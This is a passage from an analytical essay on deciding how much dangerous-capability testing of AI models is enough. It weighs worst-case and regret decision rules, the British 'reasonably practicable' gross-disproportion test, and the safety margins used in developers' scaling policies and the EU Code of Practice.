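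With higher priors, the worst case can change during testing. Suppose the priors range from 0.2 to 0.6. At first, the lowest prior is the worst case because it makes a long, useless search most likely, and the best plan is four campaigns. After four null results, the probability that started at 0.6 has fallen to 0.0024. Releasing the model would then have an expected loss of 2.4, while a fifth campaign would reduce the total to about 1.5. So she runs a fifth campaign that she had not planned, because a mistaken release now worries her more than wasted effort.

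Auster and colleagues assume that the decision-maker foresees that she would test for too long. If the set of priors is wide enough, this makes her want to stop early. But stopping for certain would expose her to a loss if the capability is present, so at intermediate stages she randomises between stopping and continuing. A Bayesian would typically still be testing at that point. Auster and colleagues compare her to a theorist who knows that she becomes obsessed with unproved theorems, and so gives up after a few attempts. A decision-maker who didn't foresee her own behaviour would test for too long but wouldn't stop early.

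The extreme case is a set containing every prior from 0 to 1. No number of null results narrows it, because someone certain that the capability was present would remain certain. Testing therefore never makes the evaluator feel safe releasing the model. Under Auster and colleagues' formulas, with the example's figures, she runs no campaigns, uses the fallback with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise releases the model. Her expected loss is 9.9 whether or not the capability is present.

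An evaluator who uses a worst-case rule could do much better if she could commit to a plan. Running four campaigns, then releasing if none finds anything, has an expected loss of 4.0 if the capability is absent and about 2.8 if it is present. She therefore has good reason to fix the number of campaigns in advance and make it hard to change.

These results depend partly on how the model treats changes of plan. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) analyses a decision-maker whose plans stay consistent over time. In its main example, greater ambiguity also lengthens her search up to a cutoff, beyond which she doesn't search at all.

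### Three rules for the same range

The table gives each plan's total expected loss, including testing, for priors of 0.001 and 0.05, the two ends of the range. The evaluator fixes each plan in advance but stops if a campaign finds the capability. Regret is how much a plan's expected loss exceeds that of the best plan for the same prior, and the last column gives the larger of each plan's two regrets.

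| Plan | Expected loss, prior of 0.001 | Expected loss, prior of 0.05 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 1.00 | 50.00 | 46.69 |
| Fallback at once | 9.99 | 9.50 | 8.99 |
| One campaign | 1.20 | 11.00 | 7.69 |
| Two campaigns | 2.04 | 3.96 | 1.04 |
| Three campaigns | 3.01 | 3.31 | 2.01 |
| Four campaigns | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.00 |

Under maxmin expected utility, the evaluator should run three campaigns, because that option has the lowest worst expected loss, 3.31. One objection is that this rule can give up a great deal for a little security. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) gives an example in which a worst-case chooser takes an envelope containing either 201 or 202 dollars over one containing either 2 dollars or one of several sums above 100,000 dollars.

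The rule can also depend on an accounting convention. The example counts no loss for withholding a dangerous model. Suppose the evaluator instead counted 10 in lost revenue and added 10 to the loss from every other option when the capability is present. A Bayesian's choice would not change. But if the priors ranged from 0 to 1, the worst-case plan would change from four campaigns to the immediate fallback.

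Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed and the economist Charles Manski has applied to choices between treatments, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one. Here it picks two campaigns. If the prior should have been 0.001, the evaluator will have spent about 1 too much. If it should have been 0.05, the plan is about 0.65 worse than the best one.

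The usual objection is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose the range of priors extended to 0.09. Two campaigns would still be best, with a largest regret of 1.97 against 2.01 for three. Now suppose a law forbids releasing an untested model. The evaluator would not have done that anyway, but the ban removes the best option for a prior of 0.001. This lowers the largest regret of three campaigns to 1.81 and leaves that of two unchanged, so the evaluator should now run three.

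Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and a minimum requirement. It ranks options by robustness, which is how far the truth could lie from the estimate before an option might fail the requirement:

robustness of a plan = the largest α for which the plan meets the requirement at every value within α of the estimate

Suppose the evaluator estimates the prior at 0.02 and requires a total expected loss of at most 3.5. Two campaigns meet this requirement for priors up to 0.038 and three for priors up to 0.080, while four fail it even at 0.02, so three campaigns are the most robust plan. The most robust plan would be two campaigns if the limit were 3 and four if it were 4, so the evaluator has to justify the limit as well as the estimate.

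Ben-Haim presents info-gap as radically different from earlier theories, but Sniedovich proves that it is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. In his proof, the decision-maker chooses both a plan and a distance α, and an imagined opponent picks the worst value within that distance. The decision-maker scores α if the plan still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Ben-Haim disputes the comparison, arguing that an info-gap model has no worst case.

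Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis is local, since it works outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. In the example, three campaigns have the same robustness whether the prior could be as high as 0.09 or 0.9. The method seems reasonable for an evaluator who trusts the estimate of 0.02 and wants a margin for error, but it offers little to one who has no idea whether 0.02 is roughly right.

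### When free evidence seems harmful

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never worsens a Bayesian's expected result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Evidence is free in this sense if it costs nothing and learning it doesn't change the outcome of any action. A test that might let a model break out of its environment is therefore not free, even if the computing costs nothing.

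The proof compares a decision-maker's average outcome with and without the evidence. If she doesn't have the evidence, she has to choose the same action whatever the result would be. Seeing the result first lets her choose the best action for it. She could still choose the same action every time, so her average outcome can't be worse with the evidence than without it.

The theorem can fail for someone with a set of priors. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes two urns that hold 10 marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and 10 are white, but the mix in each urn is unknown. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The overall chance of black is one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

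Now suppose the gambler can learn for free which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, she doesn't know what it contains, so her probability of black widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule she then refuses the bet, because its expected value could be as low as −1. If she foresees this, she will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

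This spreading of a probability is called dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that dilation conflicts with Good's result. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) showed that dilation could lead people to pay to avoid free evidence.

An ordinary campaign in the example evaluation doesn't cause dilation, because a null result lowers every probability in the set and a discovery shows that the capability is present. The risk of dilation comes from tests whose results nobody knows how to interpret.

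Suppose that testing is over and the evaluator is confident that the probability of a hidden capability is 0.008. The expected loss is 8 from release and 9.92 from the fallback. A colleague then offers a free scan of the model's internal activity, which shows one of two patterns, each half the time. Nobody knows which pattern, if either, goes with the capability. After seeing either one, the evaluator can say only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.016. She now chooses the option with the lower worst-case expected loss, which is 16 for release and 10 for the fallback, so she switches to the fallback. By her estimate before the scan, this switch raises her expected loss by 1.92. If she knows she will follow this rule, she would accept an added expected loss of up to 1.92 to avoid seeing the result.

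That seems a better reason to distrust the rule than to refuse the scan. Bradley and Steele argue that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. They prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option that no alternative beats under every prior in the set. This rule sometimes permits refusing free evidence but never requires doing so. However, it gives less guidance. With priors from 0.001 to 0.05, it would allow immediate release or one, two or three campaigns.

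An evaluator offered a free test should therefore normally accept it and decide beforehand what to do if she can't interpret the result. In the scan example, she could commit to releasing the model whichever pattern appeared, and the scan would then do no harm.

### The case for a rough prior

A Bayesian would reply that the evaluator should choose a rough prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that decision-makers could usually do so, and the example gives their view some support. Two campaigns are the best plan for any prior between about 0.006 and 0.03, so an error of a factor of two or three often doesn't change the plan. The evaluator can also average over the range from 0.001 to 0.05. Giving equal weight to the two endpoints gives a prior of about 0.026, while spreading the weight evenly on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.013. Two campaigns are the best plan under both averages, as they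 are under minimax regret.

With a single prior, a tester also avoids breaking earlier plans and paying to stay ignorant. Even Good, who considered ranges of probability more fundamental than exact values, often used exact values for simplicity.

But a prior chosen only because the evaluator knows nothing can mislead. If she treated "present" and "absent" as equally likely for that reason, her prior would be 0.5 and she should run five campaigns. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* shows that, for some prediction tasks with small samples, a Bayesian who starts from an uninformative prior predicts worse than someone who ignores the new information. A rough prior is most useful when it is based on some evidence, such as a record of retested models.

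Even with a robust rule, the evaluator still has to set the limits of the range. If the lower limit stays at 0.001, the worst-case rule requires at most one campaign when the upper limit is below about 0.006, two when it is between 0.006 and 0.03, three when it is between 0.03 and about 0.16, and four above that. The evaluator also has to supply the losses, and if the loss from a missed capability is unbounded, the worst-case choice is always the fallback.

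The detection probability may matter most. Suppose the prior lies between 0.001 and 0.05 as before, but the evaluator knows only that each campaign's detection probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. At 0.3, even the best plan with testing has an expected loss of 10.6 under the highest prior, while the fallback's loss is at most 9.99, so the worst-case choice changes from three campaigns to none. In this example, research that raised the lower limit on the detection probability would do more to justify testing than research that narrowed the range of priors.

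## A British coal mine and the test of gross disproportion

British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to justify not reducing it further, even when nobody can estimate the risk precisely. An employer can refuse a safety measure only by showing that its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The rule goes back to a death in a coal mine. An evaluator could adapt it to decide when to stop looking for a dangerous capability.

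### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large amount of material fell from the side and killed him. The side was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. It gave way at a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it, formed in this case by a fossilised tree.

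Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable". In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what those words meant and whether they excused the National Coal Board from supporting the roadway.

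The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still quotes Lord Justice Asquith's answer. He held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets its burden of proof by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The Board had not shown this, so it lost. The court also held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*, from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, still quotes that passage.

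### The duty since 1974

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives employers a general duty to protect their workers, and other people whom their work puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually call this reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. As in Edwards's case, an employer prosecuted under the Act has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

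HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says employers must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is a stricter test than simply balancing costs and benefits. Spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate if it only spared five workers bruised knees, but obviously not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, says an employer's ability to pay makes no difference.

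Regulators also sort risks into three regions, an idea that grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Society will not normally tolerate an "unacceptable" risk, whatever the benefits. A "broadly acceptable" risk is comparable to those of everyday life, such as crossing the road, and regulators rarely press for further reductions. Between the two, a risk is tolerable if the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

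The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written for the British government, gives the figures for radiation. The legal limit for a worker is 20 millisieverts a year, which is about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer under the standard model. For the public, ONR treats 0.02 millisieverts a year, or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, as broadly acceptable. Inspectors use these boundaries to decide where to focus, but the legal duty applies in all three regions. ONR points out that a risk can be unacceptable even when the employer has done everything reasonably practicable.

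### How large is "gross"?

An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is more than its benefit multiplied by a number called the disproportion factor. No court has set that number. At the Sizewell B inquiry, which reported in 1987, HSE's former director general John Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 if the risk was low and about 10 if it was high.

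HSE calls these figures rules of thumb and says it has no formula for deciding when disproportion is gross. ONR repeats them in its current guide but doesn't make them binding either. According to slides from a 2006 meeting of UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, the factor is "rarely" above about 30, but that figure has no official standing.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an invented case. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE values each death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices and each injury at a smaller sum, so the total harm comes to about £37 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years:

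benefit of removing the risk = £37 million × 25 / 100,000 ≈ £9,300

HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. With a factor of 2, it could refuse to spend more than about £19,000.

The checklist also warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious value, it does not have a compelling case for refusing a measure whose cost only narrowly exceeds the limit. If the uncertainty is a factor of 3, the cost would have to exceed about £280,000 to justify refusal convincingly.

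### The factor applied to elicitation

The simplest way to apply the test of gross disproportion here is to run another campaign unless it costs more than the disproportion factor times its expected value of sample information (EVSI). The table applies this rule to the example evaluation, where a campaign costs 1. Each EVSI is conditional on null results from all earlier campaigns.

| Campaign | EVSI when its turn comes | Cost divided by EVSI |
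|---|---|---|
| First | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| Fifth | 0.026 | 38 |

Without a disproportion factor, the evaluator stops after two campaigns. A factor of 2 or 3 requires a third campaign, and a factor of 10 requires a fourth. The pipeline operators' factor of 30 would not require a fifth. Multiplying the factor by ten adds only one or two campaigns, as does multiplying the loss by ten, because from the third campaign on, each is worth only about a fifth of the one before.

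A disproportion factor doesn't help when the first campaign has no value by itself, as with 10,000 at stake, because ten times zero is still zero. The evaluator therefore still has to compare whole plans.

### What the factor stands for

Uncertainty about the risk is one possible reason for a factor. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be a third of the estimate, equal to it, or three times as large. The average is then about 1.4 times the estimate, which would justify a factor of about 1.4, but not 10.

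Many people think one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that each kill one, and HSE allows a higher disproportion factor where the consequences are more severe.

The factor may also correct for bias, since the employer both makes the calculation and pays for the measure. In its checklist, HSE tells inspectors to look for inflated costs and underestimated benefits. If an employer stated twice the true cost and half the true benefit, inspectors would need a factor of 4 to reach the decision that the true figures would support.

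An evaluator who doesn't say which of these reasons applies can easily count the same concern twice. Suppose the harm from a missed capability is really 100, but the evaluator enters 1,000 because large accidents are especially bad. That raises the best number of campaigns from one to two. Then applying a factor of 10 for the same reason raises it to four.

In older guidance, HSE tells employers to consider how many people an accident could harm, but not the political reaction that might follow, as it did after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. HSE already takes that reaction into account when it develops regulations, so employers should not count it again.

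HSE normally subtracts savings from the cost of a measure, because counting them as benefits would multiply them by the disproportion factor. Suppose the factor is 3 and the fourth campaign in the example would produce reusable tools worth 0.3. Its net cost is then 0.7, which is more than 3 × 0.13, or 0.39, so the evaluator should stop. If the evaluator added the tools to the benefit instead, the weighted benefit would be 3 × 0.43, or about 1.3. That is more than the campaign's full cost of 1, so the campaign would wrongly appear to be required.

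### Where the analogy is weak

Props in a mine roadway reduce risk directly, whereas an elicitation campaign only provides information, which reduces risk if the evaluator then acts differently. British regulators treat the search for hazards mainly as part of risk assessment, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects an assessment to be proportionate to the risk.

The fallback is the closer equivalent of a prop. In the example, it costs 9.8 before testing and prevents an expected loss of 20, so the developer has to use it. After one null result, the fallback costs about 2.4 times what it prevents, and after two, about 12 times. The developer could therefore release after one null result if the factor were 2, but would need two if it were 10.

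This also shows a flaw in multiplying the EVSI. Without testing, the evaluator would use the fallback and nobody would be harmed. The first campaign is worth 5.8 because it saves 9.8 in needless caution but adds 4.0 in expected harm from the capabilities it misses. Multiplying that saving by 10 for the sake of safety makes little sense.

A better method is to multiply the loss from a missed capability by the factor and then work out the best plan again. In the example this gives the same answers, three campaigns at a factor of 2 and four at a factor of 10. It also stops the evaluator from releasing the model too early if testing is cut short. An evaluator who multiplied both the loss and the EVSI by 10 would run five campaigns.

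ALARP is also hard to apply to elicitation because it relies heavily on "relevant good practice", the controls that competent people already use in similar situations. An employer who follows good practice often needs no cost-benefit analysis. ONR says good practice is less helpful in novel cases, where it is usually only a starting point. Elicitation is a novel case, since methods that work on one model often fail on the next. The fixed safety margins in some developers' policies might eventually become good practice, but nobody has yet shown that they are large enough.

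ALARP also assumes that somebody can estimate the risk. In the invented record of retested models, reasonable assumptions gave priors from 0.006 to 0.17. The fourth campaign would cost 26 times its EVSI at the lowest prior and 0.8 times at the highest. A developer could use the low prior to refuse the campaign even under a factor of 10, but one who accepted the high prior would have to run it even without a factor.

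When estimates are this rough, the burden of proof probably matters more than the factor. A developer that had to prove gross disproportion could not simply assume a prior of 0.006 or a detection probability of 0.8. If it could not defend its figures, it would have to use the fallback, no matter how many null results it had collected.

### The charge of waste

Many economists would object to any factor above 1. At a factor of 10, the chemical company spends £93,000 to prevent harm worth £9,300, or about £13 million per death prevented if other injuries are valued the same way. If road improvements could save a life for £1.3 million, spending the same money on them would save ten times as many people. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends consistent values for preventing deaths, partly to limit measures whose benefits do not justify their costs.

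Defenders of the factor can reply that a company allowed to save the £93,000 would not spend it on roads. The people living near the plant bear the risk and may receive none of the saving. A factor can also improve decisions if companies' figures are biased, as long as the factor is about as large as the bias.

The economists' objection is harder to answer within a testing team. Across 10,000 models like the one in the example, a factor of 10 would add about 19,600 in testing costs and prevent about 7,700 in losses. People who could run a first campaign on another model, worth 5.8, should not spend their time on a fourth campaign worth 0.13. A team with more models than it can test should rank campaigns by value and cost, without applying a disproportion factor.

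Some safety spending in the nuclear industry has been wasteful. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce argues that ALARP sometimes leads to demands for ever lower risks with negligible benefit. During the British assessment of the ABWR reactor, its designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means 0.1 microsieverts a year, it is about the dose from eating a banana, according to Devanney's *ALARA in action*. At HSE's 2003 values, which double the figure for a death from cancer, avoiding that dose is worth about 1.3 pence a year per person. A disproportion factor of 10 would raise this to 13 pence.

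So the factor is unlikely to explain the filters. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, thinks ONR insisted on them because other designs had already met the same requirement. In another case from the Taskforce, some inspectors treated a 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel at Sizewell B as good practice for the ABWR, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One proposed solution needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. Both cases mainly show the danger of copying earlier practice. Requirements could ratchet up in a similar way in AI if every company had to match the most extensive test any rival had run.

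The legal test may change. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about factory noise, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that the Taskforce wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate" to the risk. His law firm had proposed almost the same wording.

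In March 2026 the UK government promised legislation to clarify proportionality and said that it would not reduce protection. By September, only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). In November, the government still planned to finish its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*).

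### Proposals for AI

Some researchers have begun to discuss ALARP in relation to AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies it to complex models, including neural networks, that engineers might use in safety-critical work. It compares the harm from wrong or misused outputs with the benefits of using the model. This task is closer to ordinary engineering than to searching for a hidden capability, because the engineers know what they want the model to do and can check how often it fails.

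*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts ALARP with AI developers' current methods. Developers mostly set capability thresholds, and many also consider marginal risk, the extra risk over a baseline such as existing models. The paper warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can grow unnoticed. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last. An ALARP duty would avoid this problem, since a developer would have to consider what more it could reasonably do to reduce the risk from its own model, however dangerous its rivals' models were.

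*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends that developers borrow from established safety engineering when they write safety cases. It notes that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinitely severe, and suggests that keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) eases the problem. Under ALARP, a developer might deploy a system if the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But this works only if the loss is finite, because no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

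## Fixed safety margins in developers' policies and European rules

Under ALARP, an employer has to judge each safety measure separately. Engineers often use a simpler method. They estimate the largest load a beam will have to carry, multiply it by a fixed factor and build for the result. Evaluators can similarly use a safety margin, a fixed amount that they add to a model's measured capability or subtract from the danger threshold to allow for capability that testing missed.

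*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons for a safety margin. The developer may have elicited the capability poorly, elicitation methods may improve later, and the developer may need months of warning before its models reach the threshold.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into safety levels, with stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the next level, aiming for a "safety buffer" of 6x in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in training methods. A model that only just set off the warning would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

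Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. This left little margin for capabilities the tests had missed. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning and its effective compute then grew fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 would remain. Epoch AI estimated that some techniques applied after training improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

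Anthropic allowed for such techniques separately. It counted a model as dangerous if the model could do the dangerous task after extra work that used the best elicitation methods the company knew and cost less than 1% as much as the model's training. The remaining factor of 1.5 therefore had to cover only what the testers overlooked.

The buffer could also limit the damage if a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would then stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model altogether.

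On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers, and one round finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Stating the buffer as a number made it easier for the company to say that it had missed its target than if it had promised only an "adequate" buffer.

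### METR's adjustable margin

The example protocol that METR (2024) published in March 2024 has no fixed margin. Evaluators first give the model tasks at seven levels of difficulty, each level taking a skilled person about four times as long as the one before. They add up the success rates to get a level L, and convert it into a time horizon:

horizon in hours = 4ᴸ / 60

For example, a model has a horizon of about 1.7 hours if it always succeeds at the easiest level, succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four, and never succeeds above that.

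The developer then adjusts this score for what could happen after the test, and compares the result with its danger thresholds. If it plans to publish the weights, it must allow for fine-tuning by outsiders, and if it plans to train a larger version, it must allow for the extra training. METR offered only one general figure, which it called very conservative. It thought a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%, even after a fourfold increase in scale. METR wrote this for the models of early 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

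In the accompanying elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) tries to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without requiring evaluators to do all the work. They improve the model's performance on practice tasks, run the real test and then sort the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. They include software bugs and refusals. Evaluators correct them and rerun the task, or simply count it as a success.
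- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. These stand, provided that the evaluators made a serious effort to prevent them on the practice tasks.
- Trade-offs have a fix that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. Evaluators can correct them during the test, or work on them beforehand and let any that remain stand.

METR's method puts part of the safety margin into the score itself by counting spurious failures, such as refusals, as successes. If a model completes two tasks out of ten and refuses three others, the method could raise its score from 20% to 50% before the developer adds any further margin. METR's *Resources* presents this as a balance between safety and cost that a small, experienced team could hopefully achieve within a month. The resulting score may be too high if evaluators mistake a real failure for a spurious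 one, or too low if they mistake a spurious failure for a real one.

Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. METR wants someone to check both declarations later by having another team try to beat the result and by comparing the model's future performance with the projection. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines.

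### The rules in 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no numerical margin. The company dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance in October 2024, saying that evaluation science was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

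Anthropic's current policy recommends that all developers in the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if other developers do not. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its test results, its estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the 2026 rewrite also dropped the company's commitment to pause, although it did not lower any existing safeguards.

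Anthropic still leaves some room for error in practice. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise works like a safety margin defined by comparison with an earlier model instead of by a number.

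OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, has no numerical margin either. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and promises to account for the uncertainty. Its evaluators are supposed to approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds.

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A revision in February 2025 replaced this schedule with alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may become dangerous before the next round of testing. The company can adjust these thresholds if progress speeds up, but the framework does not specify how far below the dangerous level of capability they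 must be.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for poor elicitation, later gains in capability and ways around the safeguards, but the Code doesn't specify its size. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

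Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and they think danger thresholds should include safety margins. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, an outsider cannot tell whether a margin is large enough.

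A California law may discourage companies from publishing a numerical margin. Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a margin of 6 and uses 5 has plainly broken its promise, but this would be much harder to prove if it had promised only an "appropriate" margin.

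### The prior and loss ratio behind a margin

Even a developer that never writes down a prior or a loss ratio relies on some combination of them when it chooses a margin. Suppose the model's true capability is H times its measured capability, where H is uncertain, and the model is dangerous if its true capability is at least R times the measured one. The prior is then the probability that H is at least R. With a loss ratio of L, Kaur's rule favours release if

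P(H ≥ R) × L ≤ P(H < R)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as

P(H < R) ≥ L / (1 + L)

The best margin is the smallest R that meets this condition. It is the L/(1 + L) quantile of H, the value that H stays below with probability L/(1 + L). At a loss ratio of 100, the margin must cover the headroom in about 99% of cases, which matches the threshold of just under 0.01 in the example evaluation.

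Suppose H follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose also that its median is 5, so half of all models could do more than five times what testing showed. The table gives the best margin for three values of the standard deviation of H's logarithm, which measures how much headroom varies between models.

| Loss ratio | Share of cases the margin must cover | Margin, spread of 0.5 | Margin, spread of 1 | Margin, spread of 1.5 |
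|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 16 | 51 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 23 | 110 | 515 |

Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 2 hours and would be dangerous at 50 hours. The model is dangerous only if its headroom is at least 25, and the probability of that is about 0.05 if the spread is 1. At a loss ratio of 10, the margin is 19, so the developer should release the model. At a loss ratio of 100, the margin is 51, so the developer should use the fallback.

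The formula can also show what loss ratio would justify a given margin. With a median of 5 and a spread of 1, a margin of 6 is right only if the loss ratio is about 1.3, meaning that missing a dangerous capability is hardly worse than needless caution. With a median of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the same margin is right at a loss ratio of about 70. Neither pair of figures describes what Anthropic believed in 2023, since part of its buffer covered the growth in training between tests. But justifying a margin of 6 for hidden headroom requires some such combination of median, spread and loss ratio.

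### Why engineers keep fixed factors

Structural engineers can calculate the probability that a design will fail, yet they still use fixed safety factors. Doorn and Hansson (2011) compared the two methods in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* and concluded that they complement each other. A fixed factor gives some protection against unexpectedly heavy loads and weak materials, which engineers can often describe with probabilities, but also against faulty theories, unknown ways of failing and human error, which they usually can't. Similarly, a margin that an evaluator chose to cover better scaffolds might also cover an unnoticed software bug.

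A fixed margin is also easy to audit, because an outsider only has to check one multiplication. It leaves less room for argument near a release date, when a developer could otherwise pick the lowest prior it could defend. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that experts should agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, before they have any results to dispute. The same reasoning applies to margins.

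A developer can still evade a fixed margin by measuring capability badly. If careless elicitation halves the measured capability, a margin of 19 protects no better than a margin of 9.5 with careful elicitation. Any policy or rule that sets a margin therefore also has to require good elicitation, as the EU Code does.

Engineers have also had much better evidence for choosing their factors. The committees that write building standards set a target probability of failure, model how loads and materials vary, and adjust the factors until typical designs come close to it. For ordinary buildings, the European standard EN 1990 suggests a target of about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years. Where a collapse would be especially serious, the target is about 1 in 120,000, and designers can allow for this stricter target by raising the loads in their calculations by about a tenth.

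In the AI illustration with a spread of 1, a similar reduction in the chance of a miss, from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101, multiplies the margin by 2.7. The results differ mainly because loads and materials vary much less, relative to their averages, than the headroom in the illustration. Nobody has enough data on AI models to say whether the real spread is closer to 0.5 or 1.5, and the table shows how much the difference matters.

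### Why one margin does not fit every case

A single margin is too strict for some risks and too weak for others. Suppose a developer uses a margin of 19 for every risk, with the median of 5 and spread of 1. If a capability would be dangerous at ten times the measured level but has a loss ratio of only 1, the developer will withhold the model needlessly. If another capability would be dangerous at 25 times the measured level and has a loss ratio of 100, the developer will release a model it should have withheld. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations could make evaluators lose the trust they will need when a real danger appears.

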